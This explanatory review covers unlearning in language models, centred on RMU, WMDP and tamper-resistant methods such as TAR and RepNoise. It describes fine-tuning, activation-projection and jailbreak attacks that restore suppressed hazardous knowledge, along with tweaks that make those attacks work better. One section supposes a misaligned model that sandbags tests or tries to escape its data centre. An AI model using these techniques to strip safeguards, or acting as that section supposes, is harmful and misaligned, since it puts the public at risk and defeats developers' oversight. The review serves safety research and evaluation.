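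This kind of restoration would often be pointless as an attack, because anyone who copies the neurons from the original model already has a model that never unlearned anything. An attacker without the original would have to identify the disruptive neurons by their behaviour and silence them. Arditi and Chughtai's projection is closer to what such an attacker could do, since it changes only the unlearned model's activations.

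The study also suggests why the most successful methods rely on noise. A developer gives the unlearning method a limited body of forget text, but the benchmark covers cybersecurity in general, including facts that are not in that text. Erasing only the facts in the forget text would leave the others intact and score badly, while training the model to recognise the topic and disrupt its own processing can lower accuracy on all of them. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap think that real erasure might therefore do poorly on today's tests, and that a trained model may be unable to forget completely what the forget text leaves out. They suggest separating hazardous knowledge from the rest during training.

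That conclusion goes further than the experiments, which covered existing methods on public models and did not include Anthropic's commercial systems. Shone and Dunlap also did not test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the noise that spoils a multiple-choice answer might spoil written instructions too.

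## The reply that the attack lies outside the threat model

Li and colleagues gave the clearest example of this reply when defending RMU, in the paper that introduced the method and the WMDP benchmark. They wrote that their threat model did not cover fine-tuning after unlearning. They argued that a company that keeps its model's weights private can always make unlearning the last step before it serves the model. They also fine-tuned an unlearned model and reported that the hazardous knowledge came back.

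### The attacker in the WMDP paper

A diagram in the paper's introduction shows a company with a closed model and a malicious user who has two ways of getting hazardous information from it. The user can write adversarial prompts, or can send harmful training data to the company's fine-tuning service. In either case the company applies unlearning before it serves the model, so events happen in this order:

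1. The customer uploads training data, and the company fine-tunes the model on it.
2. The company applies unlearning to the fine-tuned model.
3. The company serves the result, and the customer can only send prompts.

A relearning attack needs fine-tuning after step 2, which this design doesn't allow. The protection comes entirely from the order of the steps, so even a method that left all the hazardous knowledge in the weights would be safe from relearning, as long as the company let nobody train the model afterwards. RMU's purpose in this design is to make the model fail on hazardous questions despite the customer's training, whatever prompts the customer tries.

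The company would have to repeat step 2 for every customer's model. With RMU, this takes fairly little compute, since RMU changes only three layers and Li and colleagues considered runs of just 150 to 500 updates. But their main experiments started from public models such as Zephyr-7B, so they don't show how well RMU would work on a model that a malicious customer had just trained on hazardous text.

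Li and colleagues ran their relearning test because RMU changes so few layers that they suspected it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They used Mistral-7B rather than Zephyr-7B, which is derived from it, because Zephyr's chat training made it hard to fine-tune on raw text. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off, and its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. They concluded that RMU does not reduce the risks from open-weight models, and encouraged others to work on the problem. The published results come from the first release of the method, so they apply to CUT, RMU's predecessor, but later studies found the same weakness in RMU.

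Li and colleagues go further in the paper's limitations section, writing that malicious actors can trivially reintroduce the unlearned information once the weights are public. They add that their work will not address the resulting risks if open models become as capable as closed ones. They still see some benefit in applying unlearning to an open model before release, because people could not then misuse it without first modifying it.

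### The exchange about RMU

In the post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai restored part of an RMU model's knowledge by clearing noise from its activations. The WMDP team left several comments. The first commenter explained that the WMDP paper had mostly dealt with fine-tuning through a provider's service, such as OpenAI's, where the defender can still apply unlearning after the attacker has fine-tuned. With this attacker in mind, the team had examined only linear probes and GCG, an automatic search for jailbreak prompts. The commenter welcomed tests against a broader set of attackers and did not dispute the results.

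The same commenter was unsure whether RMU still counted as unlearning or was closer to a robust form of refusal. Zou and colleagues had since extended RMU to other kinds of harm under the name "circuit breaking", which the commenter thought might fit better. The choice of name affects the dispute because "unlearning" suggests that the knowledge is gone. A circuit breaker only has to interrupt the model when it starts to produce something hazardous, which it can do while the knowledge remains in the weights.

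One of the post's two authors agreed that the paper had made its threat model explicit, and suggested a way to distinguish the methods. Refusal works like a classifier in front of the model, so an attacker who fools the classifier gets the full capability. Unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the capability itself. RMU is hard to place in this scheme because it disrupts the model's processing only when the text is hazardous, so part of the model still acts as a classifier. Someone who removes the disruption gets much of the capability back.

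A later commenter, who also wrote as a member of the WMDP team, pointed out that the team had acknowledged in the original paper that its method was vulnerable to attackers with the weights, and had demonstrated this in an experiment, the Mistral test. Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of the paper who comments under the name Dan H, added that the team had been working on the problem for months and had made substantial progress.

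He was referring to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, in which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) write that a few steps of fine-tuning can trivially remove both refusal and unlearning safeguards. Seven of the paper's fifteen authors had also worked on WMDP, so part of the WMDP team went on to treat the excluded attack as a problem to solve.

In an earlier discussion, Hendrycks was more direct about the team's original aim. When a critic described RMU as an attempt to remove knowledge from language models, he agreed that this had been the aim of both the paper and the method. He wrote that the team looked for weaknesses for another month after publication and found none. Over that time, he came to see RMU mainly as circuit breaking, with a bit of unlearning. In his account, RMU destroys some information that the model needs to function on hazardous topics, but that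 information is recoverable.

### Four forms of the reply

An author can object that an attack assumes too much about the attacker's access, knowledge, budget or goal.

The WMDP paper assumes that the attacker never holds the weights and cannot train the model after unlearning. To dispute this, someone has to show that real attackers do have such access, or that providers do not follow the order in the diagram.

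An author could instead object that the attacker would lack the necessary data. This would be a fair objection to the Mistral test, which used the forget set itself. Li and colleagues also seem to assume that the attacker supplies the information when they write of "reintroducing" it, although elsewhere in the paper they describe fine-tuning as "recovering" it.

The objection is much weaker against attacks that use other text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, public medical articles were enough to make an unlearned model produce harmful knowledge, and Łucki and colleagues needed only ten examples from the retain set. The objection still has some force, because Chen and colleagues recovered little from one of their Llama models with retain data alone.

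A defence can also be worthwhile if it makes an attack take too much effort. Li and colleagues, for example, expect unlearning to raise the barrier to entry and so reduce the number of people with the skill and access to cause a catastrophe, especially among low-skilled attackers. This argument does not require the knowledge to be irrecoverable.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much work the attack takes. In the GCG experiment, Li and colleagues used one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The model treated with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a data-centre GPU. By this measure, RMU made the attack much more laborious, although two prompts are a very small sample. But an attacker who can fine-tune the model doesn't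 need to do this search, and if the model is open-weight, only one person has to do the fine-tuning, since others can download the restored copy.

The last form of the reply concerns the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues wanted to reduce a model's ability to answer hazardous questions. An attack that only detected that a certain biology paper had been in the training data would not bear on that aim, though it might expose a serious failure in a method that promised privacy. A commenter on *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report* made a similar distinction between uses. The commenter thought the method in question looked weak against attacks it had not trained against, which made it less promising for high-stakes uses where nobody knows what attack to expect. It might still suit an application in reinforcement learning, where the developer understands the attack better.

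This form of the reply does not protect RMU from the relearning results, because those attacks recovered answers to the same questions that Li and colleagues wanted the model to fail. For a method that promises to delete personal data, appealing to a different goal can weaken the defense. A person who withdraws their data has no particular attacker in mind and may simply want it gone. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* notes that withdrawing access to data may require proof of unlearning, which is not always possible to give. A provider cannot supply that proof by showing that its customers cannot fine-tune the model.

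Only the reply about access is clearly documented. The record includes a stated exclusion, tests by critics that went beyond it, and the team's answer. The WMDP paper discusses data and effort to describe its limits and benefits, not to rebut a particular attack. Explicit replies from other developers of unlearning methods are hard to find, although peer reviews and the responses to them may contain more.

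Some researchers have instead accepted criticism and revised their work. Jacob G-W, who helped develop an unlearning method, discussed it with a critic on the AI Alignment Forum. His team had retrained the unlearned model on general educational web text, partly to repair damage from the unlearning. The critic objected to using this retraining as a test, and G-W called the criticism valid. The team reran the test with text from the model's training distribution, which included some of the biology forget set. Deeb and Roger had also corrected their birthday data when a reviewer questioned it.

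### What an outside attack can refute

Let $R$ be the claim that unlearning has removed the knowledge from the weights, and let $S_A$ be the claim that no attacker with access $A$ can get it out of the model. Leaving aside what a model could infer from the knowledge it keeps, removal protects against every attacker:

$$R \Rightarrow S_A \quad \text{for every } A.$$

Suppose an attacker with greater access $B$ extracts the knowledge from the model without having put it there. Then $S_B$ and $R are both false. But $S_A$ may still be true, because a model can hold knowledge that the weaker attacker cannot reach. The reply is therefore correct about the scoped claim, $S_A$, but has no bearing on the unscoped claim, $R$.

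The WMDP paper contains claims of both kinds, which is one reason why its critics and its authors could each find support in it.

| Claim in the WMDP paper | After the relearning results |
|---|---|
| On the standard test, RMU brings multiple-choice accuracy close to guessing | Stands |
| A provider who unlearns last can prevent relearning | Stands, if the provider keeps to that order |
| Linear probes recover almost nothing from RMU models | Stands, as a finding about probes |
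| RMU does more than superficially hide the information | Doubtful |
| Even a jailbroken model lacks the hazardous knowledge | False for much of the knowledge that WMDP tests |
| Unlearning does not prevent relearning in open models | Confirmed |

Li and colleagues say only that the probe results suggest the fourth claim. The fifth is more important because they use it to explain why unlearning should work against jailbreaks. They argue that a jailbreak can make a model willing to answer but cannot give it knowledge that it does not have. This derives the scoped claim, that prompts cannot reach the knowledge, from the unscoped claim that the knowledge is gone. If the knowledge is still in the weights, the argument fails and the scoped claim needs separate evidence.

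Such evidence is mixed. RMU withstood the rewordings that Jang and colleagues tried, but not the adapted jailbreak that Łucki and colleagues found using the model's weights. The relearning attacks therefore do not refute the scoped claim, but they remove the main reason Li and colleagues gave for believing it.

Other researchers define unlearning broadly enough to rule out the reply. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), which examines RMU and LLMU, requires that nobody be able to recover the information by fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. Łucki and colleagues also take the aim to be complete removal. RMU fails by these definitions. An author who promised only to keep hazardous answers from the users of a closed model can reasonably object that they never promised complete removal. The WMDP team can less easily make that objection, since Hendrycks confirmed that removal had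 been their aim.

### Attacks as threats and attacks as measurements

Researchers use relearning attacks to test whether a real attacker could obtain the knowledge, and also whether the knowledge is still in the weights. The answer to the first question depends heavily on who can fine-tune the model. For the second, fine-tuning is a way of measuring what the weights contain, so the evaluator's access doesn't need to match an attacker's.

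Li and colleagues' own tests went beyond their stated attacker, who sees only the model's output and its raw scores for possible next tokens. They used linear probes, which read internal activations, and GCG, which calculates gradients through the weights. A customer could run neither on a closed model. The team used probes because a model with a low multiple-choice score might still have the knowledge and refuse to answer. The probes found almost nothing, and the team took this as evidence that RMU had done more than hide the knowledge.

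Fine-tuning, like probing, tests whether RMU removed knowledge from the model, and it turned out to be the more sensitive test. Anyone who counts a probe's failure as evidence that the knowledge was removed should also count successful fine-tuning as evidence that it was not. Customers' inability to fine-tune the model after unlearning is not a reason to discount this evidence, because they cannot train probes on its activations either.

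The two uses also call for different experiments. To assess a threat, the evaluator should give the attacker the best data that a real one could get, including text that contains the answers, because a model that gives out hazardous instructions is equally dangerous whether it retained them or has just learned them. To measure what the weights hold, the evaluator has to keep the answers out of the data. The Mistral test reasonably simulates what someone could do with an open-weight model, but it is a poor measure of removal because the model may have relearned the material from the forget set.

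Arditi and Chughtai's experiment is the reverse case. They found the disruptive directions, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, by comparing the RMU model's activations with the original model's, and then removed both. This recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy on biology and about 45% on cybersecurity. The experiment would be pointless as an attack because it requires the original model, which never lost the knowledge. But it is strong evidence that the recovered knowledge was still in the RMU model, since two directions cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions.

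They did not claim that all the knowledge remained. For example, the repaired model answered a question about drug resistance in influenza fluently but incorrectly. They suggested that RMU also has a deeper effect, perhaps because it redirects neurons that used to help the model with hazardous topics, but their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

Partial recovery sets a minimum for how much knowledge a model retains, and a better method can raise that minimum. The fine-tuning attack by Łucki and colleagues later recovered more of the biology knowledge from the same public model, so much of what had seemed deeply unlearned was still recoverable.

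*Red teaming LLM unlearning*, a post about a method called LUNAR, separates the two purposes. The experimenter began with an "oracle" attack that used both the original and the unlearned weights. LUNAR's change to the weights lay almost entirely along one direction, and removing that direction restored every answer in the forget set. The experimenter then tried a "blind" attack that did not rely on the original weights, which is closer to what a real attacker could do.

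A test can sometimes show that a capability remains after unlearning without any attack on the model. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) examines interventions that researchers often describe as removing capabilities. Switching off a single internal feature stopped Google's Gemma 3 from writing French, but the model could still understand it. An ordinary comprehension test is enough to show that the capability was not gone, and restricting who may access the model would not change that result.

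Tests that use a model's weights can also matter to a company that never releases them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) proposes attacks on weights and activations as a direct test of open-weight models and an indirect way to gauge weaknesses to prompts that nobody has thought of yet. It compares such tests to designing buildings for several times the load they will carry. If fine-tuning shows that the knowledge is still in the model, the company is relying on no customer finding a prompt that retrieves it.

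However, testing a model against stronger attacks than it is expected to face can be too pessimistic. Xu and colleagues tested a model that resisted their prompts but not fine-tuning. If a company served a model like that and never let customers train it, an unlearning method that had removed very little might still protect the company adequately.

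## Who can fine-tune a model in practice

The reply by Li and colleagues assumes that a company keeps its weights private and applies unlearning last. That assumption is false for open-weight models. For closed models, whether it holds depends on what the company lets customers do and how well it guards the weights.

### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model can change it, and many people do. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that in May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested models whose safeguards someone had removed. The Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 itself, using Heretic, a tool from the code-sharing site GitHub. This took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about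 the lethal dose of ricin.

Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release in 2025, and had downloaded them 13 million times. Both figures are his own count, and one person can account for many downloads.

The test removed refusals but did not reverse unlearning. Llama 3.3 already contained the knowledge needed to answer but had been trained to refuse. Heretic uses abliteration, which finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing and removes it. A model that has unlearned a topic may answer without refusing and still produce nonsense, so removing refusals would not be enough to recover the lost knowledge.

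The test is still informative about attackers. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that removing safeguards used to take a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average person. A relearning attack takes more skill than running Heretic, because the attacker has to choose a suitable text and learning rate. But someone could build those choices into a tool too, and its users would not need to understand them.

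*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes two further problems for developers who release weights. Users can switch off any filter supplied with the model, and the developer can't recall copies that have been downloaded. When outside evaluators found that a version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Similarly, a developer who learns of a new relearning attack after releasing a model's weights can't withdraw the copies that are vulnerable to it.

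Casper and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks of the WMDP team, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make this sufficiently laborious. For open weights, then, Hendrycks and RMU's critics agree about access and can disagree only about how much effort a safeguard adds.

Open models also limit what unlearning can achieve in closed ones. An attacker has little reason to defeat the unlearning in a closed model if an open model is nearly as capable. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 6 to 12 months. These figures describe general capability, and the lag in hazardous knowledge could be longer or shorter. If it is similar, unlearning in a closed model delays a determined attacker by months, unless the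 developers of open models also find a safeguard that survives fine-tuning.

### Positions and rules on open weights

In the summer of 2026, American companies argued publicly over whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which supports open release. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban. They argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that openness lets many researchers find and repair weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

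Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He thinks open models may be riskier because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. But he sees no safety benefit in forbidding American businesses to use them, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

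Amodei wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubts the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years.

Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips, hosting and software that open models need. They disagree about whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks. Neither side claims that a developer can stop people from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded.

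Mandatory tests of an unlearned open model will have to include fine-tuning to measure its risk, because the model could look safe if tested only with prompts. Amodei also mentions research on training models differently from the start. AE Studio (2026), a company that worked on this research with Anthropic, describes it as keeping dangerous knowledge in separate modules that the developer removes before release.

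The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. The chapter calls for safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks as examples. It also calls on developers to take account of how they release the model. A company could therefore argue that it needs less protection against fine-tuning if its model is closed, but not if it publishes the weights.

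### Fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning services let customers train a closed model without access to its weights. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an early attack through such a service. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with requests for malware and hate speech. The attack removed refusals and did not recover unlearned knowledge, but it showed that a customer could cheaply undo a closed model's safeguards. The brief concludes that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

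OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, on which customers start training jobs themselves. OpenAI gives this timetable:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers |

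Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

Until then, the minimum job size doesn't stop an attacker who still has access. OpenAI accepts training files with as few as ten examples, the number Łucki and colleagues used against RMU. Nobody has shown that this attack would work on an OpenAI model, and it would matter only if the company had used unlearning on that model.

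Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, instead extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers in February 2026, according to a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). A developer that licenses its model to another company therefore has to consider that company's fine-tuning policy as well as its own. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, but restricting that service would not stop an attacker, who could download the same models and train them elsewhere.

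Both companies screen fine-tuned models for harmful content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes two checks. Before training, an automatic system examines the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds too much. After training, the system runs simulated conversations with the model and checks its replies for the same content. Customers can't deploy a model that produces too much of it, and they can't change the thresholds.

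OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test of the finished model. OpenAI evaluates the model on examples from several categories, including violence and sexual content, and blocks deployment if the model fails too many in any category.

These checks could miss a relearning attack. General biology text restored RMU's scores in experiments by Łucki and colleagues, and it contains nothing that Microsoft's data check screens for. Microsoft's check of the finished model might not detect the change either, because none of its four categories specifically concerns knowledge of dangerous viruses or software vulnerabilities. A model could explain in neutral, textbook language how a pathogen spreads. However, other safeguards that providers may apply when the model is in use, such as filters on its replies, could still block a hazardous answer.

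The WMDP scheme instead requires the company to apply unlearning after the customer fine-tunes the model. OpenAI's and Microsoft's documentation describes testing and blocking at this stage but doesn't mention unlearning. Either company could apply it without saying so, but there is no public evidence that they do, and no other provider appears to have announced doing so.

One reason may be the effect on legitimate customers, since RMU also damages harmless knowledge close to the unlearned topic. If a security firm paid to fine-tune a model on its own reports about software flaws, and the provider then made the model unlearn cybersecurity, the model could lose much of the skill the firm had paid for. The provider would also have to check after every fine-tuning job that unlearning had worked.

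A provider could get much of the same protection by asking each fine-tuned model questions that test for the forgotten hazardous knowledge, and refusing to deploy the model if its score had risen noticeably. Customers whose training had not brought the knowledge back would keep their models unchanged. The provider would need questions in more than one format, since Feng et al. and Shone and Dunlap found that multiple-choice letters and full-text answers can lead to different conclusions about what a model knows.

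### Harmless fine-tuning that restores knowledge

Relearning doesn't require an attacker. A company that makes study aids might fine-tune an unlearned model on biology textbooks to explain photosynthesis at the right level. If the model behaved like the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, this could bring back hazardous knowledge the provider had meant to remove. The company might not notice, because it would have no reason to look for that knowledge.

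This case does not fit the usual threat model, because the person who fine-tunes the model means no harm and someone else may later misuse it. A student using the study aid has the lowest level of access and can only ask questions, yet can still get the knowledge because a customer with greater access restored it by accident.

Studies of refusals make such accidents plausible. The Stanford HAI brief is based on *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, and Casper and colleagues list harmless fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour and capabilities. Microsoft (2026) warns that a model's safety training can be more fragile than development teams assume once someone adapts the model for a new use. For unlearning, the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with small open models, and no study has documented a customer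 accidentally restoring unlearned knowledge in a commercial product.

The likelihood of such an accident depends on the model and the text. In tests by Chen and colleagues, retain data alone restored most of the lost knowledge in some models and little in another. Customers also use a wide range of learning rates and amounts of data. A provider with thousands of customers would be running thousands of different relearning tests without intending to or looking at the results.

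The provider's own updates pose the same risk. Companies often keep training a model after release, for example to improve its coding or how it interacts with users. The WMDP scheme relies on unlearning coming after other training, so a company that trains the model further would need to apply the method again or test whether the knowledge has returned.

### Stolen weights and insiders

A closed model is safe from fine-tuning by outsiders only while its weights stay private. The signatories of the open-weights letter point out that closed models can be breached. A thief who copied the weights could do anything that someone who downloads an open model can do, and no provider would screen the training data or monitor the use.

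Unlearning would help against theft only if the thief got the unlearned copy and not the original. The company might well have kept the original as a backup or as the starting point for customers' fine-tuning jobs, and someone who stole it would not need a relearning attack. For unlearning to offer any protection, the company would have to delete the original or guard it more closely than the version it serves, and use an unlearning method that resists fine-tuning.

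An employee with permission to run training jobs could fine-tune the unlearned model on the company's own computers, or use an earlier version, without stealing anything. In the discussion of Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, one reader suggested that keeping dangerous knowledge from malicious people was more a problem of security and authentication than of AI. The reply was that a provider can almost never tell whether an outside account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, and that insiders might misuse models inside the company.

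Insiders are easier for the company to monitor than anonymous customers. There are fewer of them, the company knows who they are, and it can record who starts a training job or opens a file of weights. These measures protect the model regardless of how much knowledge remains in its weights. The company can rely on a method that only suppresses knowledge as long as these measures work, but suppression adds little protection if they fail.

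The reply's factual premise therefore holds for a closed model whose provider offers no fine-tuning to customers, keeps every copy of the weights secure, and does no further training after unlearning. It can also hold when a provider sells fine-tuning, as long as the provider repeats the unlearning or tests for the lost knowledge before serving each fine-tuned model. The premise will be more realistic for OpenAI's models after the company closes its self-serve fine-tuning platform to the remaining customers in January 2027 than it was when the WMDP paper appeared in 2024. People who can only send prompts can still try jailbreaks, and the provider still has to show that these fail.

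### When the model itself is the adversary

Besides the risk from customers and thieves, Roger also wants to remove knowledge in case a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a model might try to escape its developers' control, and removing certain knowledge could make that harder.

Roger would start by removing information that is very hard to work out from scratch, such as virology and most facts about the model's own situation, including who runs the company that built it. A model that knows no biology would struggle to threaten people with a biological weapon. He thinks removing this information would probably help even if the model could reason at length in a form no one could read.

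Other information would be easier for the model to rediscover, such as known types of software vulnerability, persuasion techniques, and descriptions of how an AI system might pretend to share its developers' aims. Removing this information would help mainly if the developers also monitored the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. The model would have to reason about the information to rediscover it, and the monitors could notice. Models that work on defences in these areas would keep the knowledge, so a company might run several versions of one model, each with different information removed.

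False information could serve the same purpose. Roger imagines that 90% of the vulnerabilities a model knows about are fake. To break out of a data centre, the model would have to pick a real one, and trying a fake one would probably get it caught.

Restricting who can download or train a model doesn't stop the model itself from using any knowledge that remains in its weights in a usable form. Suppression that depends on the wording of a prompt might fail if the model reasoned about the topic in unusual terms, much as Hindi filler text bypassed ELM's suppression in experiments by Jang and colleagues. Developers might also restore the knowledge by accident when training the model on related tasks.

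Fine-tuning is still a good test in this case, even though nobody expects an attacker to use it. A misaligned model might sandbag, meaning that it deliberately gives wrong answers in an ordinary test. The retraining in Deeb and Roger's test pushes the model to try to answer, so Roger expects the test to be fairly robust against this.

The case for this use depends on removal working, and Deeb and Roger found no method that removed much of what models had learned in their original training. Roger also thinks better methods would still have limits. A model that can help students with cybersecurity competitions has the skills to help criminals, and removing knowledge can't separate the two uses. Removal also can't stop a model from reading the missing information in a document it is given, or from working it out again. He expects more capable models to do this more often, and does not think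 that removing information would reduce the risk from a radically superintelligent system.

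## Methods built to withstand fine-tuning

Several research groups have responded to relearning attacks by including attackers who fine-tune the model in their threat models. Some train a finished model to resist the attack, while others try to build a model that never contains the hazardous knowledge.

### Training against simulated attacks

In their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), Tamirisa and colleagues simulate attacks on a model while they train it, looking for weights that are hard for an attacker to fine-tune. Their attacker has the weights and can do only a limited amount of fine-tuning, for example 500 steps. They don't consider jailbreak prompts, and they exclude anyone with a significant fraction of the compute used for the original training, since such a person could train an unprotected model instead.

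The method starts from a model that has already unlearned the topic in some ordinary way. Each round of training then combines an inner attack with an outer defence:

1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text, using settings drawn from a prepared set of attacks.
2. The developer measures how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text, and calculates which change to the weights would make it do worse.
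3. The developer averages this change over several simulated attacks and applies it to the original model, along with a change that preserves performance on harmless text.

In symbols, the aim is to find weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{retain}\, L_{retain}(\theta).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the attacked copy of the model, and $L_{TR}$ is low when that copy still does badly on hazardous text. $L_{retain}$ preserves the model's predictions and activations on harmless text, and the two $\lambda$ factors set the balance between the terms. Gradient ascent and RMU minimise a loss on the current model, whereas $L_{TR}$ is computed on the model after an attack.

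Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how each starting weight affects every step of the simulated fine-tuning, which may not be feasible. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They calculate the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it to the original model.

The choice of $L_{TR}$ turned out to matter a great deal. When they simply maximised the attacker's loss, it shot up in the first few steps of fine-tuning and then came down again. They got better results by maximising the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions,

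$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ coming next. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the run. Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks with different data, learning rates, optimisers and batch sizes, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

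TAR takes a lot of compute because every round includes several simulated attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparisons for that reason and because it was delicate. The paper also cites earlier tests in which TAR made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

Rosati and colleagues published representation noising, or RepNoise, in 2024. It trains a model, without simulating an attacker, so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. RMU does something similar at a single layer. RepNoise is meant to leave no harmful information for fine-tuning to recover. Rosati and colleagues reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defence.

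### How these defences failed

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the published TAR and RepNoise models. They chose them partly because each came with a clear threat model, and they kept their attacks within it. It is therefore much harder to argue that these attacks fall outside the threat model than it was for RMU.

Some of the attacks succeeded only because Qi and colleagues repeated them. The RepNoise code presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat.

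They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, with five random seeds each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that the WMDP biology score stayed near chance after two of these attacks and reached about 45% after the third. In the new runs, the highest score for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The published figures fell within the range of the five runs, so nothing suggests they were wrong, but an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result.

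Qi and colleagues then investigated why some attacks on TAR failed. The gradients were very large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which probably disrupted the weights and ruined the model. They therefore started with a very low learning rate, raised it over 100 steps instead of 30, and lowered it again later. The loss now fell smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered most of the biology score. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen the entropy loss to avoid a defence that works only at the start of fine-tuning, but the finished model seems to have had much the same weakness.

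Fine-tuning with LoRA also largely broke the safeguard, which Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported but did not emphasise in their claims. They also reported results averaged over all their attacks, which would be appropriate if attackers picked an attack at random, but a real attacker would look for one that works.

Both methods appear to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Fine-tuning on TAR's retain set, which was not supposed to contain any of the unlearned material, restored most of the biology score. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless questions and answers restored much of the harmful behaviour. The neuron study by Shone and Dunlap, which included TAR, also suggests suppression.

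At the request of TAR's developers, Qi and colleagues reported most of their results on a newer version of the model. The older version had a further weakness that didn't require fine-tuning to expose. Its accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's standard chat format and scored the written answers. The newer version didn't have this problem, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

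The claims for TAR have also become more modest. Qi and colleagues quote a version of the paper that claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tests against 28 attacks. Another version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and tests against up to 26 attacks. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, well within the larger claim but outside a threat model that allows only 500. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that some of these runs were much longer than necessary, so a 500-step attack might also have worked.

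### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues took a different approach with their image classifiers, in which fine-tuning had brought back forgotten pictures. They looked for properties of the weights that predicted which unlearned models would resist. One was the distance $\|\theta_u - \theta_o\|_2$ between the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and the original weights $\theta_o$. The other was whether the loss stayed low along the straight line between them,

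$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_o + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

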